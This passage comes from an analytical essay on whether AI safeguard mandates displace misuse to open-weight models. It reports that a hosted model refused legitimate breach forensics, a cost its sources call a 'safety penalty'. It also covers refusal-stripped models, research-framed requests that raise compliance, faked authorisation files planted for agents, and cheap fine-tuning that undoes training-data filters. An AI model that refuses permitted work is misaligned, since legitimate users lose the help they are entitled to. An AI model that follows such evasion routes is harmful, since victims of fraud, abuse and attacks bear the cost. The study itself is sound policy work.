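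Anyone who wanted such images already had other ways to get them. In a 2023 forum advertisement reproduced by Hughes and colleagues, a seller offered to make "any girl nude" for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. People with a suitable computer could also make the images themselves using an open-weight generator. If these alternatives had been good enough for everyone who wanted such images, loosening Grok's restrictions would have moved abuse from other tools to Grok without adding much.

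It seems more likely that the change added a great deal of abuse. Using an open generator requires installing software, finding a suitable model and learning how to run it. Buying from the seller requires finding a criminal forum and paying a stranger. Grok required only an account and a written request, on a site where people already posted photographs of themselves and one another. Apparently many people will make abusive images if it takes one sentence but not if it takes an afternoon's work, even when the result is much the same.

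The surge in thefts of Hyundais and Kias in the United States is a close parallel, because the opportunity there also existed for years before most of the eventual offenders used it.

The Grok surge is the strongest evidence against the view that safeguards on hosted models are pointless once open alternatives exist. It has two weaknesses, however. Nobody has counted the images made with all tools before and after the change, so some of the surge may have come from people who already used open generators or paid services. Abuse on a public social network is also far easier to notice than abuse on a private computer, so the visible surge may overstate the rise in the number of images. (It does not overstate the harm in the same way, because a public image can hurt the victim more than one that nobody else sees.)

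The Grok case is also evidence about loosening a safeguard, and tightening one may not have the opposite effect. Someone who learned from Grok that such images are easy to make may look for another generator once Grok refuses. A safeguard added after a surge could therefore displace more misuse than one that was there from the start.

### Terrorism

For terrorism, the available tests measure which requests models will answer, not which models terrorists choose. In a 2026 pilot benchmark, testers put terrorist requests to 23 open-weight models and four hosted ones. They asked each question only once, even after a refusal, and used no jailbreaks. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

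Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the stated purpose was harmful, and with 42 per cent of the same requests when the stated purpose was research. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security and planning. Two open-weight models that third parties had modified to remove refusals complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

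These results are only indirect evidence about displacement. A would-be terrorist who wants help with planning has little reason to leave an ordinary model, since falsely claiming to be doing research is often enough to get help. Someone who wants to make explosives has more reason to look for a model that won't refuse. Switching to an open-weight model with its refusals intact might not help them, because the safest models in the test included open-weight ones as well as Claude. The large difference was between models that still had their safety training and models that had lost it.

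The benchmark tested only written answers and covered a small share of the ways terrorists might misuse AI. Real attackers would also ask follow-up questions, so the figures probably understate what they could get from the ordinary models. The two stripped models were already closer to the worst possible score, so their results had less room to worsen.

Terrorists have tended to favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain. A hosted chatbot fits that description best for someone acting alone with no technical skill. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed takes more effort to set up on a private computer, but the user has no account for a provider to report or close. FAR.AI's warning that terrorists could "shop around" among models is therefore plausible, but the benchmark provides no example of anyone doing it.

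### Defenders who leave restricted models

Some of the best-documented cases of switching to open-weight models involve legitimate security workers. In July 2026, Hugging Face's responders turned to GLM-5.2 after their main hosted model refused to analyse forensic data from a breach, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Talos calls the obstruction of such work a "safety penalty".

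These cases are well documented because defenders, unlike criminals, can say openly which model refused them and what they used instead. They show that a refusal can lead a capable user to switch to an open-weight model during a single job. Criminals may not switch as readily, because Hugging Face's staff work with open-weight models for a living, have the hardware to run them, and were in the middle of an emergency.

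Defenders can sometimes keep using hosted models. One apparently legitimate researcher in the Talos logs gave a hosted model a file listing the systems the client had authorised for testing, the systems that were off limits and the rewards on offer. The model cooperated throughout and helped to document more than 40 findings. But the groups that CrowdStrike studied placed similar files in their agents' folders to make unauthorised attacks look approved. A provider that stops accepting such files will therefore drive away some honest testers along with the criminals.

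Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that each organisation should choose its own safeguards and be able to lift some of them temporarily under authorised circumstances. This would suit defenders, and also Cisco, which sells them security systems. But someone would have to check who counts as authorised.

Some people choose open-weight models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Hughes and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to sort their forum threads because they wanted to keep the data on their own computers. This choice reduced the quality of the sorting. About 80 per cent of the threads the model picked out were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong category. A rise in downloads after a mandate could come from researchers like these as well as from criminals displaced from restricted models.

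### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these sources compares the amount of misuse before and after a change in safeguards. Van Ours and Vollaard could estimate displacement among car thieves because they had theft rates from before the immobiliser. A similar estimate for AI would require data on the amount of misuse on open-weight models before and after a provider tightened its safeguards, and an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

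The last of these matters most, because open-weight models keep getting better and cheaper. Suppose that 100 hackers use them in January and 160 in July, and that a large provider tightens its safeguards in April. If the number was already growing by ten a month, the earlier trend accounts for the whole increase of 60, and there is no sign of displacement. If the number had been steady for a year, the safeguards may have displaced up to 60 hackers. ReliaQuest's finding that preferences have shifted is consistent with both scenarios.

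Comparisons are also difficult because AI companies often strengthen safeguards when they release a more capable model. The added capability attracts misusers, which can hide the deterrent effect of the safeguards. The Dutch study left out cars that gained an immobiliser during a major redesign for this reason, but it is harder to find AI models that gained a safeguard without a redesign.

The Cambridge forum archive could support a rough test of whether misuse has moved to open-weight models. Its posts are dated and academics can license the data, so a researcher could count threads about offline models each month around late 2024, when jailbreaks for the main chatbots became scarce. The counts would measure discussion rather than crime, but they would at least include a baseline from before the change.

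Hughes and colleagues suggest prices as another measure. If safeguards on hosted image generators work, people who make sexual images for money should be able to charge more, and the price should fall when a big provider drops its restrictions. Falling hardware costs would also push prices down, so a researcher would look for a sudden drop instead of a gradual one. Grok's change in early 2026 is an obvious case to test, but the only prices Hughes and colleagues give are from 2023.

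## Calculating the net effect of a mandate

Nobody has the data to measure how much misuse a safeguard mandate would prevent overall, but simple arithmetic can show what the answer depends on. The calculation below uses four inputs, and readers who doubt any of the values can substitute their own.

### The formula

Call the models that the law binds in practice "covered", and all others, including downloadable models without working safeguards, "uncovered". The inputs are:

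- c, the share of all misuse that people attempt on covered models
- b, the share of those attempts that the mandate newly blocks
- m, the share of blocked attempts that move to uncovered models
- h, the harm a moved attempt does, relative to the harm the original would have done

The fall in total harm is then:

net reduction = c × b × (1 − m × h)

The first part, c × b, is the gross effect. An attempt counts towards b only if the user would have got help without the mandate and does not get round the new safeguard. m × h is the share of the blocked harm that returns through displacement.

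If people make 1,000 equally harmful attempts, with c = 0.7, b = 0.5, m = 0.6 and h = 0.5, they make 700 of them on covered models, and the mandate blocks 350. Of those 350, 210 move to uncovered models, where each does half as much harm, so together they do as much harm as 105 of the original attempts. The mandate therefore reduces harm by the equivalent of 350 − 105 = 245 attempts, or 24.5 per cent.

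Suppose the capability lag shrinks and h rises to 0.9. The 210 moved attempts then do as much harm as 189 original attempts, so the net reduction falls to 161, or 16.1 per cent. The gross effect is still 35 per cent, so a provider that counted only blocked attempts would notice no difference.

All these values are illustrative, and the evidence behind them is uneven:

| Input | Value used | Evidence |
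|---|---|---|
| c | 0.7 | No count exists. Hackers' logs suggest heavy use of hosted models, but open-weight models are the main tools for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. |
| b | 0.5 | Jailbreak tests show large differences between companies, but not how much real misuse a common standard would block. |
| m | 0.6 | Forum posts and one documented switch by a hacker. |
| h | 0.5 or 0.9 | Capability tests, mostly in hacking. |

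The evidence for h is strongest because researchers can compare success rates directly. If an attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a hosted model and 20 per cent with an open-weight model, h is 0.5, assuming that each success does the same damage and the attacker makes the same number of attempts.

### When a mandate would increase harm

Displacement increases total harm only if m × h exceeds 1, where m is the share of blocked attempts that move to open-weight models and h is the harm a moved attempt does relative to the original. Since m cannot be more than 1, a moved attempt would have to do more harm than the original. If 60 per cent of blocked attempts move, h must be above 1.67, and if 30 per cent move, it must be above 3.33.

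A weaker model can do more harm than a stronger one if nobody is watching its user. The provider of a hosted model may notice a criminal's pattern of requests, close the account and inform the police. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the developer of an open-weight model cannot trace misuse back to its source, which makes harm hard to prevent and remedy. They add that a hosted service can attach hidden labels to the images and text it produces, whereas someone running the weights privately can leave them out. Fake images without labels are harder for websites to detect.

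Suppose a criminal using a hosted model succeeds in 40 per cent of attacks, and the provider bans him after five attacks, so he succeeds twice. With an open-weight model he succeeds in only 20 per cent of attacks, but he makes 25 before anyone stops him, so he succeeds five times. In this case h is 2.5. If that were typical and the other inputs stayed as before, the mandate would increase total harm by 17.5 per cent.

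This requires a provider whose monitoring worked well before the mandate. The novice who broke into 14 companies had spare stolen installations of Claude, so a ban would have been only a small setback for him. An h above 1 is most plausible for patient criminals who attack many victims, and least plausible for someone who wants a single image.

### Why averages can hide the most harmful misusers

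The 1,000 attempts in the example were all equally harmful, which real misuse is not. If the most dangerous people are also the most likely to move, simple averages overstate the benefit. Suppose a mandate blocks 100 people:

| | Casual misusers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Number blocked | 90 | 10 |
| Harm each would have done | 1 | 20 |
| Share who move | 20% | 90% |
| Relative harm after moving (h) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
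| Total harm blocked | 90 | 200 |
| Harm that returns | 5.4 | 162 |

The mandate prevents only 42 per cent of the blocked harm, because 167 of the 290 units return. To get this result from the formula, an analyst has to weight each person by the harm they would have done, which gives an m of 0.68 and an h of 0.85. If everyone is weighted equally, m is only 0.27, because 27 of the 100 people move, and their average h is 0.5. The formula then gives 86.5 per cent.

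Separate estimates for different kinds of misuser would be better still. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. These groups affect one another, though, because a professional team that publishes a model without refusals raises m for ordinary users.

### The marginal-risk approach

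Decisions about open-weight models already involve a similar calculation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging such a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web search or other existing means. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

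Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, and describes the existing risk and defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the open model adds to that risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

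They also applied the method, judging the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. The judgement on images has held up better than the one on software flaws, which is now out of date because by autumn 2026 an open-weight model could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

By the same reasoning, an unprotected hosted model adds only a share of the harm from each attempt that a safeguard could block, because the rest would happen anyway through other models. That share is 1 − m × h, which is 70 per cent when h is 0.5 and 46 per cent when h is 0.9.

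Companies have used this reasoning to justify weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the reduction did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

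The argument works only if m × h is close to 1. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that misusers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Switching from a closed model to an open one may be especially hard.

The argument can be right for one company but wrong for a law that binds all of them. Suppose only one company strengthens its safeguards, and 80 per cent of the blocked attempts move to equally capable hosted models. The company then prevents only 20 per cent of the harm those attempts would have caused. If a mandate protects the other hosted models too, and the remaining substitutes are open-weight models with m at 0.6 and h at 0.5, the figure rises to 70 per cent. Williams and colleagues quote a related point from Google DeepMind's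 own framework, that some protections reduce risk effectively only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

The choice of baseline has drawn the most criticism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much risk AI adds compared with a world in which attackers get no significant help from it. Comparing a new model with the AI models already available gives a smaller number. If ten successive releases each add 5 per cent to the risk, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

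The accumulated risk from open-weight models is also permanent, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with the developer's previous open release a "slippery slope". The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole idea of marginal risk, comparing it to a laboratory excusing its own chance of starting a pandemic because other laboratories are careless too. That objection is fair when marginal risk is used as an excuse but weaker when it is used for a forecast, since a government still needs to know what blocked misusers will do next.

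Tse and colleagues apply marginal risk to open-weight releases by matching precautions to a model's distance from the closed frontier, so a release well below the frontier would need only light checks. But the closed frontier is the wrong comparison for someone blocked by its safeguards, whose alternative is the best unprotected model. A new release can improve on that model while still trailing every leading hosted model. If such a release raised h from 0.5 to 0.9, the mandate's net reduction in the first example would fall by 8.4 percentage points.

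### Rare, catastrophic misuse

A percentage does not show the size of the harm it applies to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. An average reduction is also misleading for a catastrophe, such as a biological attack that kills thousands, because a single successful attack may matter more than hundreds of failed ones.

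If people make ten attempts a year at such an attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the average wait for the first success is ten years. A mandate that reduced the effective number of attempts by 24.5 per cent would lengthen the wait to about 13 years. This delay is valuable, but describing it as preventing a quarter of a catastrophe would be misleading.

When an attack needs abilities that only frontier models have, it is clearer to treat the mandate as a delay equal to the capability lag. AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for hacking and describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such a period an "adaptation buffer" and argues that trying to indefinitely stop a fixed level of ability from spreading would fail, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly.

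The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Let f be the share of the remaining danger that they remove each month, for example by fixing software flaws, and L the delay in months. If defenders would work at the same pace without the delay, it prevents this share of the risk:

1 − (1 − f)^L

Suppose a new hacking ability creates a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack in its first month of general availability, and defenders reduce the monthly chance by 20 per cent each month. Without a delay, the monthly chances are 1 per cent, 0.8 per cent, 0.64 per cent and so on, which add up to about 5 per cent. With a five-month delay, the monthly chance has already fallen to 0.33 per cent when attackers start, so the total is about 1.6 per cent, roughly two thirds lower.

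If defenders do nothing, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a month once attackers get the ability, no matter when that happens. The delay makes five months safer but does not reduce the monthly risk after that, so the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years falls from 45 per cent to 42 per cent.

| Danger removed per month | 2-month delay | 5-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
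| 1% | 2% of risk prevented | 5% | 7% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 30% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 79% |

The best available test of how fast defenders work is Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. After its first month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and fix flaws, rather than by how quickly they could find them. Seven months after the launch, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked 217 (0.6 per cent) as fixed.

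A delay of a few months would be nearly worthless if all defenders worked at that pace, but the true pace is probably faster. The record covers only open-source software, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some findings may also not be real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

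*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares a delay that isn't used to prepare to China's zero-Covid policy. That policy kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had accepted the vaccines, which were also less potent than Western ones. Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, water companies and ports, which may be unable to install fixes or run new defensive tools even when these exist.

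Ee and Kraprayoon write that delay also slows access to useful technology and reduces outside scrutiny of developers' claims. These drawbacks are greater when a company restricts a whole model to selected partners than when it releases the model with safeguards, as a mandate would allow.

A delay of a few months helps less against biological attacks. Toner's examples of preparation include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Governments could tighten screening fairly soon, but new vaccines usually take years, so f is probably small over a delay of four to seven months.

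The delay also ends early if the safeguards fail. If ten determined attackers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. A safeguard that blocks 90 per cent of attempts would be excellent against fraud, but it gives little reason to assume that nobody can misuse a model to cause a catastrophe.

### Which inputs matter most

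For everyday misuse, the inputs can be ranked by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their values in the first example (c = 0.7, b = 0.5, m = 0.6, h = 0.5). The ranges are rough judgements:

| Input | Range | Net reduction | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, attempts newly blocked | 0.05 to 0.8 | 2% to 39% | 37 |
| h, relative harm after moving | 0.1 to 1.5 | 33% to 4% | 29 |
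| c, misuse on covered models | 0.3 to 0.9 | 11% to 32% | 21 |
| m, blocked attempts that move | 0.1 to 0.9 | 33% to 19% | 14 |

The answer depends most on b, which would be close to zero at companies that already meet the standard.

The share of misusers who switch (m), which gets most of the attention in arguments about displacement, is the least important input because switching does limited damage when the substitute is only half as harmful. If h were 1.5, the same range for m would produce results from a 30 per cent reduction in harm to a 12 per cent increase, and m would become the most important input.

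The delay helps prevent catastrophic misuse only if the safeguards hold, so their strength is again the most important factor. The pace of defenders is second, and the length of the delay is third. With a five-month delay, increasing the share of the danger that defenders remove each month from 1 to 20 per cent raises the risk prevented from 5 to 67 per cent. If defenders remove 5 per cent a month, extending the delay from two months to seven raises the risk prevented only from 10 to 30 per cent.

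## Measures that would limit displacement

A safeguard mandate on hosted models does not make open-weight models less useful to the people it blocks, but other measures could. Open-weight developers could build in safeguards that are harder to remove, or withhold their most dangerous models. Platforms and computing companies could make it harder to find and run models whose safeguards have been removed, and likely victims could strengthen their defences. These measures vary a good deal in strength, and none would add safeguards to existing open-weight models the way compulsory retrofitting added immobilisers to old cars.

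### Filtering the training data

The closest counterpart to an immobiliser fitted at the factory is a model that never learned the dangerous material. Anyone fine-tuning it for misuse has to teach it the subject from scratch instead of just undoing its refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons. They listed terms that suggested such content and flagged every training document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small AI classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and keep them in the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

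The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. On questions about the removed biology, they did no better than chance, at least when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are a poor guide here because always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original test right.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the effect of the filter by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly weakened one of those other methods, did not affect the filtered models.

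However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter this way would cost less than $100. Four runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and the paper estimates that one full run needs close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

Finding the right text may cost more than the computing. The text for the attack came from a research collection that cost over $200,000 to produce, including its test questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help.

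Maiwald and colleagues trained models that analyse proteins on data with viral proteins filtered out. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but no worse for other proteins. Training it on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for at most $79. Larger models lost more through filtering and cost more to restore, but $79 is trivial for anyone able to do this work. How long a filter's protection lasts therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to find. Viral protein sequences are easy to get from public databases, whereas reliable instructions for making a weapon are scarcer.

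Developers can also train a model against the unwanted subject instead of just leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives the amount of medical text, in millions of tokens, that each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

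| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the necessary retraining by 20. This multiple rose with model size, which is encouraging because GLM-5.3 is almost 700 times larger still. But the retraining took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text the model had trained on, so the protection remains easy to remove. The model also lost some of its ability in biology, which Glarou and Jaggi wanted it to keep.

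The cost per user of reversing a filter falls when people share the result. If the work costs $50,000 and 1,000 people use the resulting model, it comes to $50 each. Filtering should therefore hinder someone working alone much more than a community that shares its models.

Only the developer can filter a model's training data, and only before training, so a developer that discovers a danger afterwards has to retrain the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers already do some filtering, so a legal duty would mainly have to specify how thorough the filtering must be. It also notes that removing whole documents discards good material along with the bad, so its method removes single tokens instead. Even a precise filter deprives legitimate scientists of the model's help with the filtered subject.

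### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon consists of experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models, suggests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a model learns these findings from specific documents and could not easily reason its way to them. The company calls this an open research question, since a capable enough model might work out what was filtered from its training data.

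Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which is one of the main things customers want from a model. A filter strict enough to remove that skill would ruin the product. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also points out this conflict. Some of the skill also comes from later training, as it did in GLM-5.3.

A hacker can also supply whatever facts a filtered model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant scientific abstract with each of 1,000 questions, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, an added protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no defence worked when attackers both retrained the model and gave it the text. This weakness affects biology too, though O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right text gains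 little from having a model read it. The text is more useful to a model in hacking, because the model can try out what it reads on a copy of the target and correct its mistakes.

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that switches off parts of a trained model. When applied strongly, it had only 36 per cent as much effect on hacking questions as it had, on average, on biology and chemistry questions. Much of the gap with biology arose because the model could answer fewer of the hacking questions to begin with. On questions it had been able to answer, the effect was similar for hacking and biology. Factual knowledge may therefore be no harder to remove for hacking than for biology, but removing facts about hacking would leave the model's programming skill.

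Filtering training data also does little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently make models harder to turn toxic.

### Rules for releasing weights

If a dangerous ability cannot be filtered out, the developer's remaining option is to withhold the weights or delay their release. To decide, the developer must test the model without its safeguards, since misusers can remove them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retrain a model for harmful tasks before release and judge it by the most dangerous version they can produce. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers cannot monitor or ban people who use open-weight models.

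Their framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, because even a version stripped of its safeguards would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model should have a staged or restricted release, and a red model should not be released. The boundaries depend on "holistic judgment" about the model, its likely misusers and society's defences. A regulator would find that hard to enforce, because two developers could test the same model and put it in different zones.

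Thinking Machines applied a simpler standard to its Inkling models. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, tested them on weapons and hacking tasks, and had four outside organisations examine the models. It published the weights after concluding that they added no material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

If every developer followed that standard, the best unprotected model would stop getting more dangerous, and the standard would restrict only developers about to take the lead among open-weight models. But a single company that ignored it would raise the level of danger the standard allows for everyone, because its model would then count as "existing".

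In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, which included training it for malicious tasks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. People have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

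*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that standards bodies and government AI institutes set common tests and thresholds, and that a model's openness should depend on its results. Most models would remain open. A model above the threshold that had clear scientific value could go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

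Vetted downloads are risky because one leak is enough to make the model's weights public. If 500 researchers hold copies and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking theirs in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A sandbox avoids this risk, but the researcher then depends on whoever runs it.

Staged release delays open access to a model. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered hosted access, and published the weights last. The stages gave defenders some time, but they did not make the published model safe. By October someone had removed its refusals and was marketing the result for hacking. The value of a staged release therefore depends on how much work defenders finish before the weights are published.

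A release rule would place little burden on most developers if it covered only models near the frontier, but deciding which models those are is harder. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Smaller models can fall below that threshold and still be adequate for much misuse. The computation used to strip safeguards falls even further below any such threshold. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens), roughly a millionth of the EU figure.

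### Duties on platforms and computing companies

Once the weights are public, the sites that distribute them are the easiest place to intervene. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites check users' identities and monitor how they use models. A law could also require the sites to test new versions of powerful models and remove those that don't refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs counted about 338 new uncensored models a month, so testing them would be affordable. A site would first have to find these models among its other uploads. Researchers have developed ways to infer which original a modified model came from, but Tse and colleagues note that a determined uploader can defeat these methods.

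Such a duty would not stop experienced users, who can share files by BitTorrent. The Grok surge suggests that casual users may not look for another tool, so the duty could still deter them. Platforms would have to pay for testing, and some legitimate users, such as security testers, would lose models they need.

The largest models need several expensive chips, so cloud providers could help limit their misuse. A provider could be made liable for renting out those chips without checking the customer, and Gomes suggests a similar approach for suppliers of restricted chips. The checks would have limited reach, because criminals already use stolen accounts and smaller models can run on a gaming computer. Providers also cannot tell from the size of a rental whether a customer is using a model to summarise hospital records or to attack a hospital.

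Gomes opposes restricting open weights and would put the controls in the chips instead. One proposal, FlexHEG, adds a tamper-proof security processor that can prove how a chip has been used without revealing the data. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines.

Chips are more like cars than weights are. They are hard to copy and eventually wear out, so a mandate for new chips would cover more of the stock each year. As with a mandate for new cars, the weakness is that older chips would keep working without the control. Gomes accepts this and compares it to the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which also allowed for a long transition. The plan would need a few companies to cooperate, above all Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which makes them. If the most capable models ran only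 on approved machines, people could no longer copy them freely, so the plan would restrict openness for those models after all.

### Using the capability lag for defence

Better defences outside the model work whichever model an attacker uses, so they are a good complement to a mandate that some misusers will escape by switching to open-weight models. For example, if a company that makes synthetic DNA refuses to supply a dangerous sequence, a customer who got the design from an open-weight model is no better off than one who got it from a hosted model.

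Companies with the most capable hosted models can help by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Thinking Machines suggests going further and letting vetted defenders retrain a model on the provider's servers. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used a retrained model to find and repair software flaws. Because the provider would keep the weights, it could still monitor users and withdraw access. But each additional defender's account is another that an attacker could steal.

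Organisations that do not make AI would have to do much of the remaining work. Özcan and colleagues want DNA suppliers to screen orders more rigorously and power grid operators to meet stricter security standards. These measures cost more than a filter and take longer to put in place. They are worth having even if displacement is small, because they also stop attackers who use a hosted model or no AI at all.

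In Tse and colleagues' framework, a model that is too dangerous to release this year may become acceptable once society's defences can withstand the harms it makes possible. This gives open-weight developers a reason to support defensive work, but also a reason to overstate its progress, so an outside body would have to judge how much is complete.

### Why models cannot be retrofitted

West Germany, Western Australia and Manitoba could make owners protect existing vehicles because officials knew who the owners were. A developer that publishes weights has no list of the people who hold them and cannot make anyone install a safer version.

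If a published model later proves too dangerous, Tse and colleagues advise shifting to measures across the wider ecosystem, which in practice means removing copies from the main sites and strengthening defences. A chip that slows down when its operating licence expires would be the closest equivalent to Manitoba's refusal to register unprotected cars. Gomes describes chips that could check a licence without an internet connection. But such a chip would also have to recognise which model it was running, which someone can make difficult by altering the weights, and the measure would not affect chips already in use.

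Delay is therefore harder to correct for open-weight models than for cars. A government can extend an immobiliser rule to old cars it first exempted, as Manitoba did when thieves changed targets, but it cannot reach open-weight models published before it regulates their release.

### Chinese models and China's draft export controls

The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so American release rules alone would not cover most of the best substitutes. European rules already apply to open-weight models in principle, but fining a Chinese developer would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Effective limits on new releases would need China's cooperation.

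On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions.

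The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse.

Some exporters must already register in advance under a requirement that took effect on the day of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

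Open releases continue for now. Thorbecke (2026) concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, published in The Straits Times, that Beijing is making clear it could stop them. Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not decided how to balance openness and control. Xi Jinping had called for both in a speech that July.

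The draft would do little about displacement as it stands, because the reported bans protect Chinese state data and technology and do not require safeguards against misuse abroad. The licensing step matters more because it would let officials demand tests with the safeguards removed before a model is released. Strict licensing would also push Chinese developers towards hosted access, where the provider can at least see what users do. Even then, developers elsewhere, including Thinking Machines in the United States and Mistral in France, could fill part of the gap.

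### The case against restricting open weights

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would itself cause displacement, because people who lost access would turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and informal copies, which nobody supervises. American authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that their staff were using forbidden AI tools.

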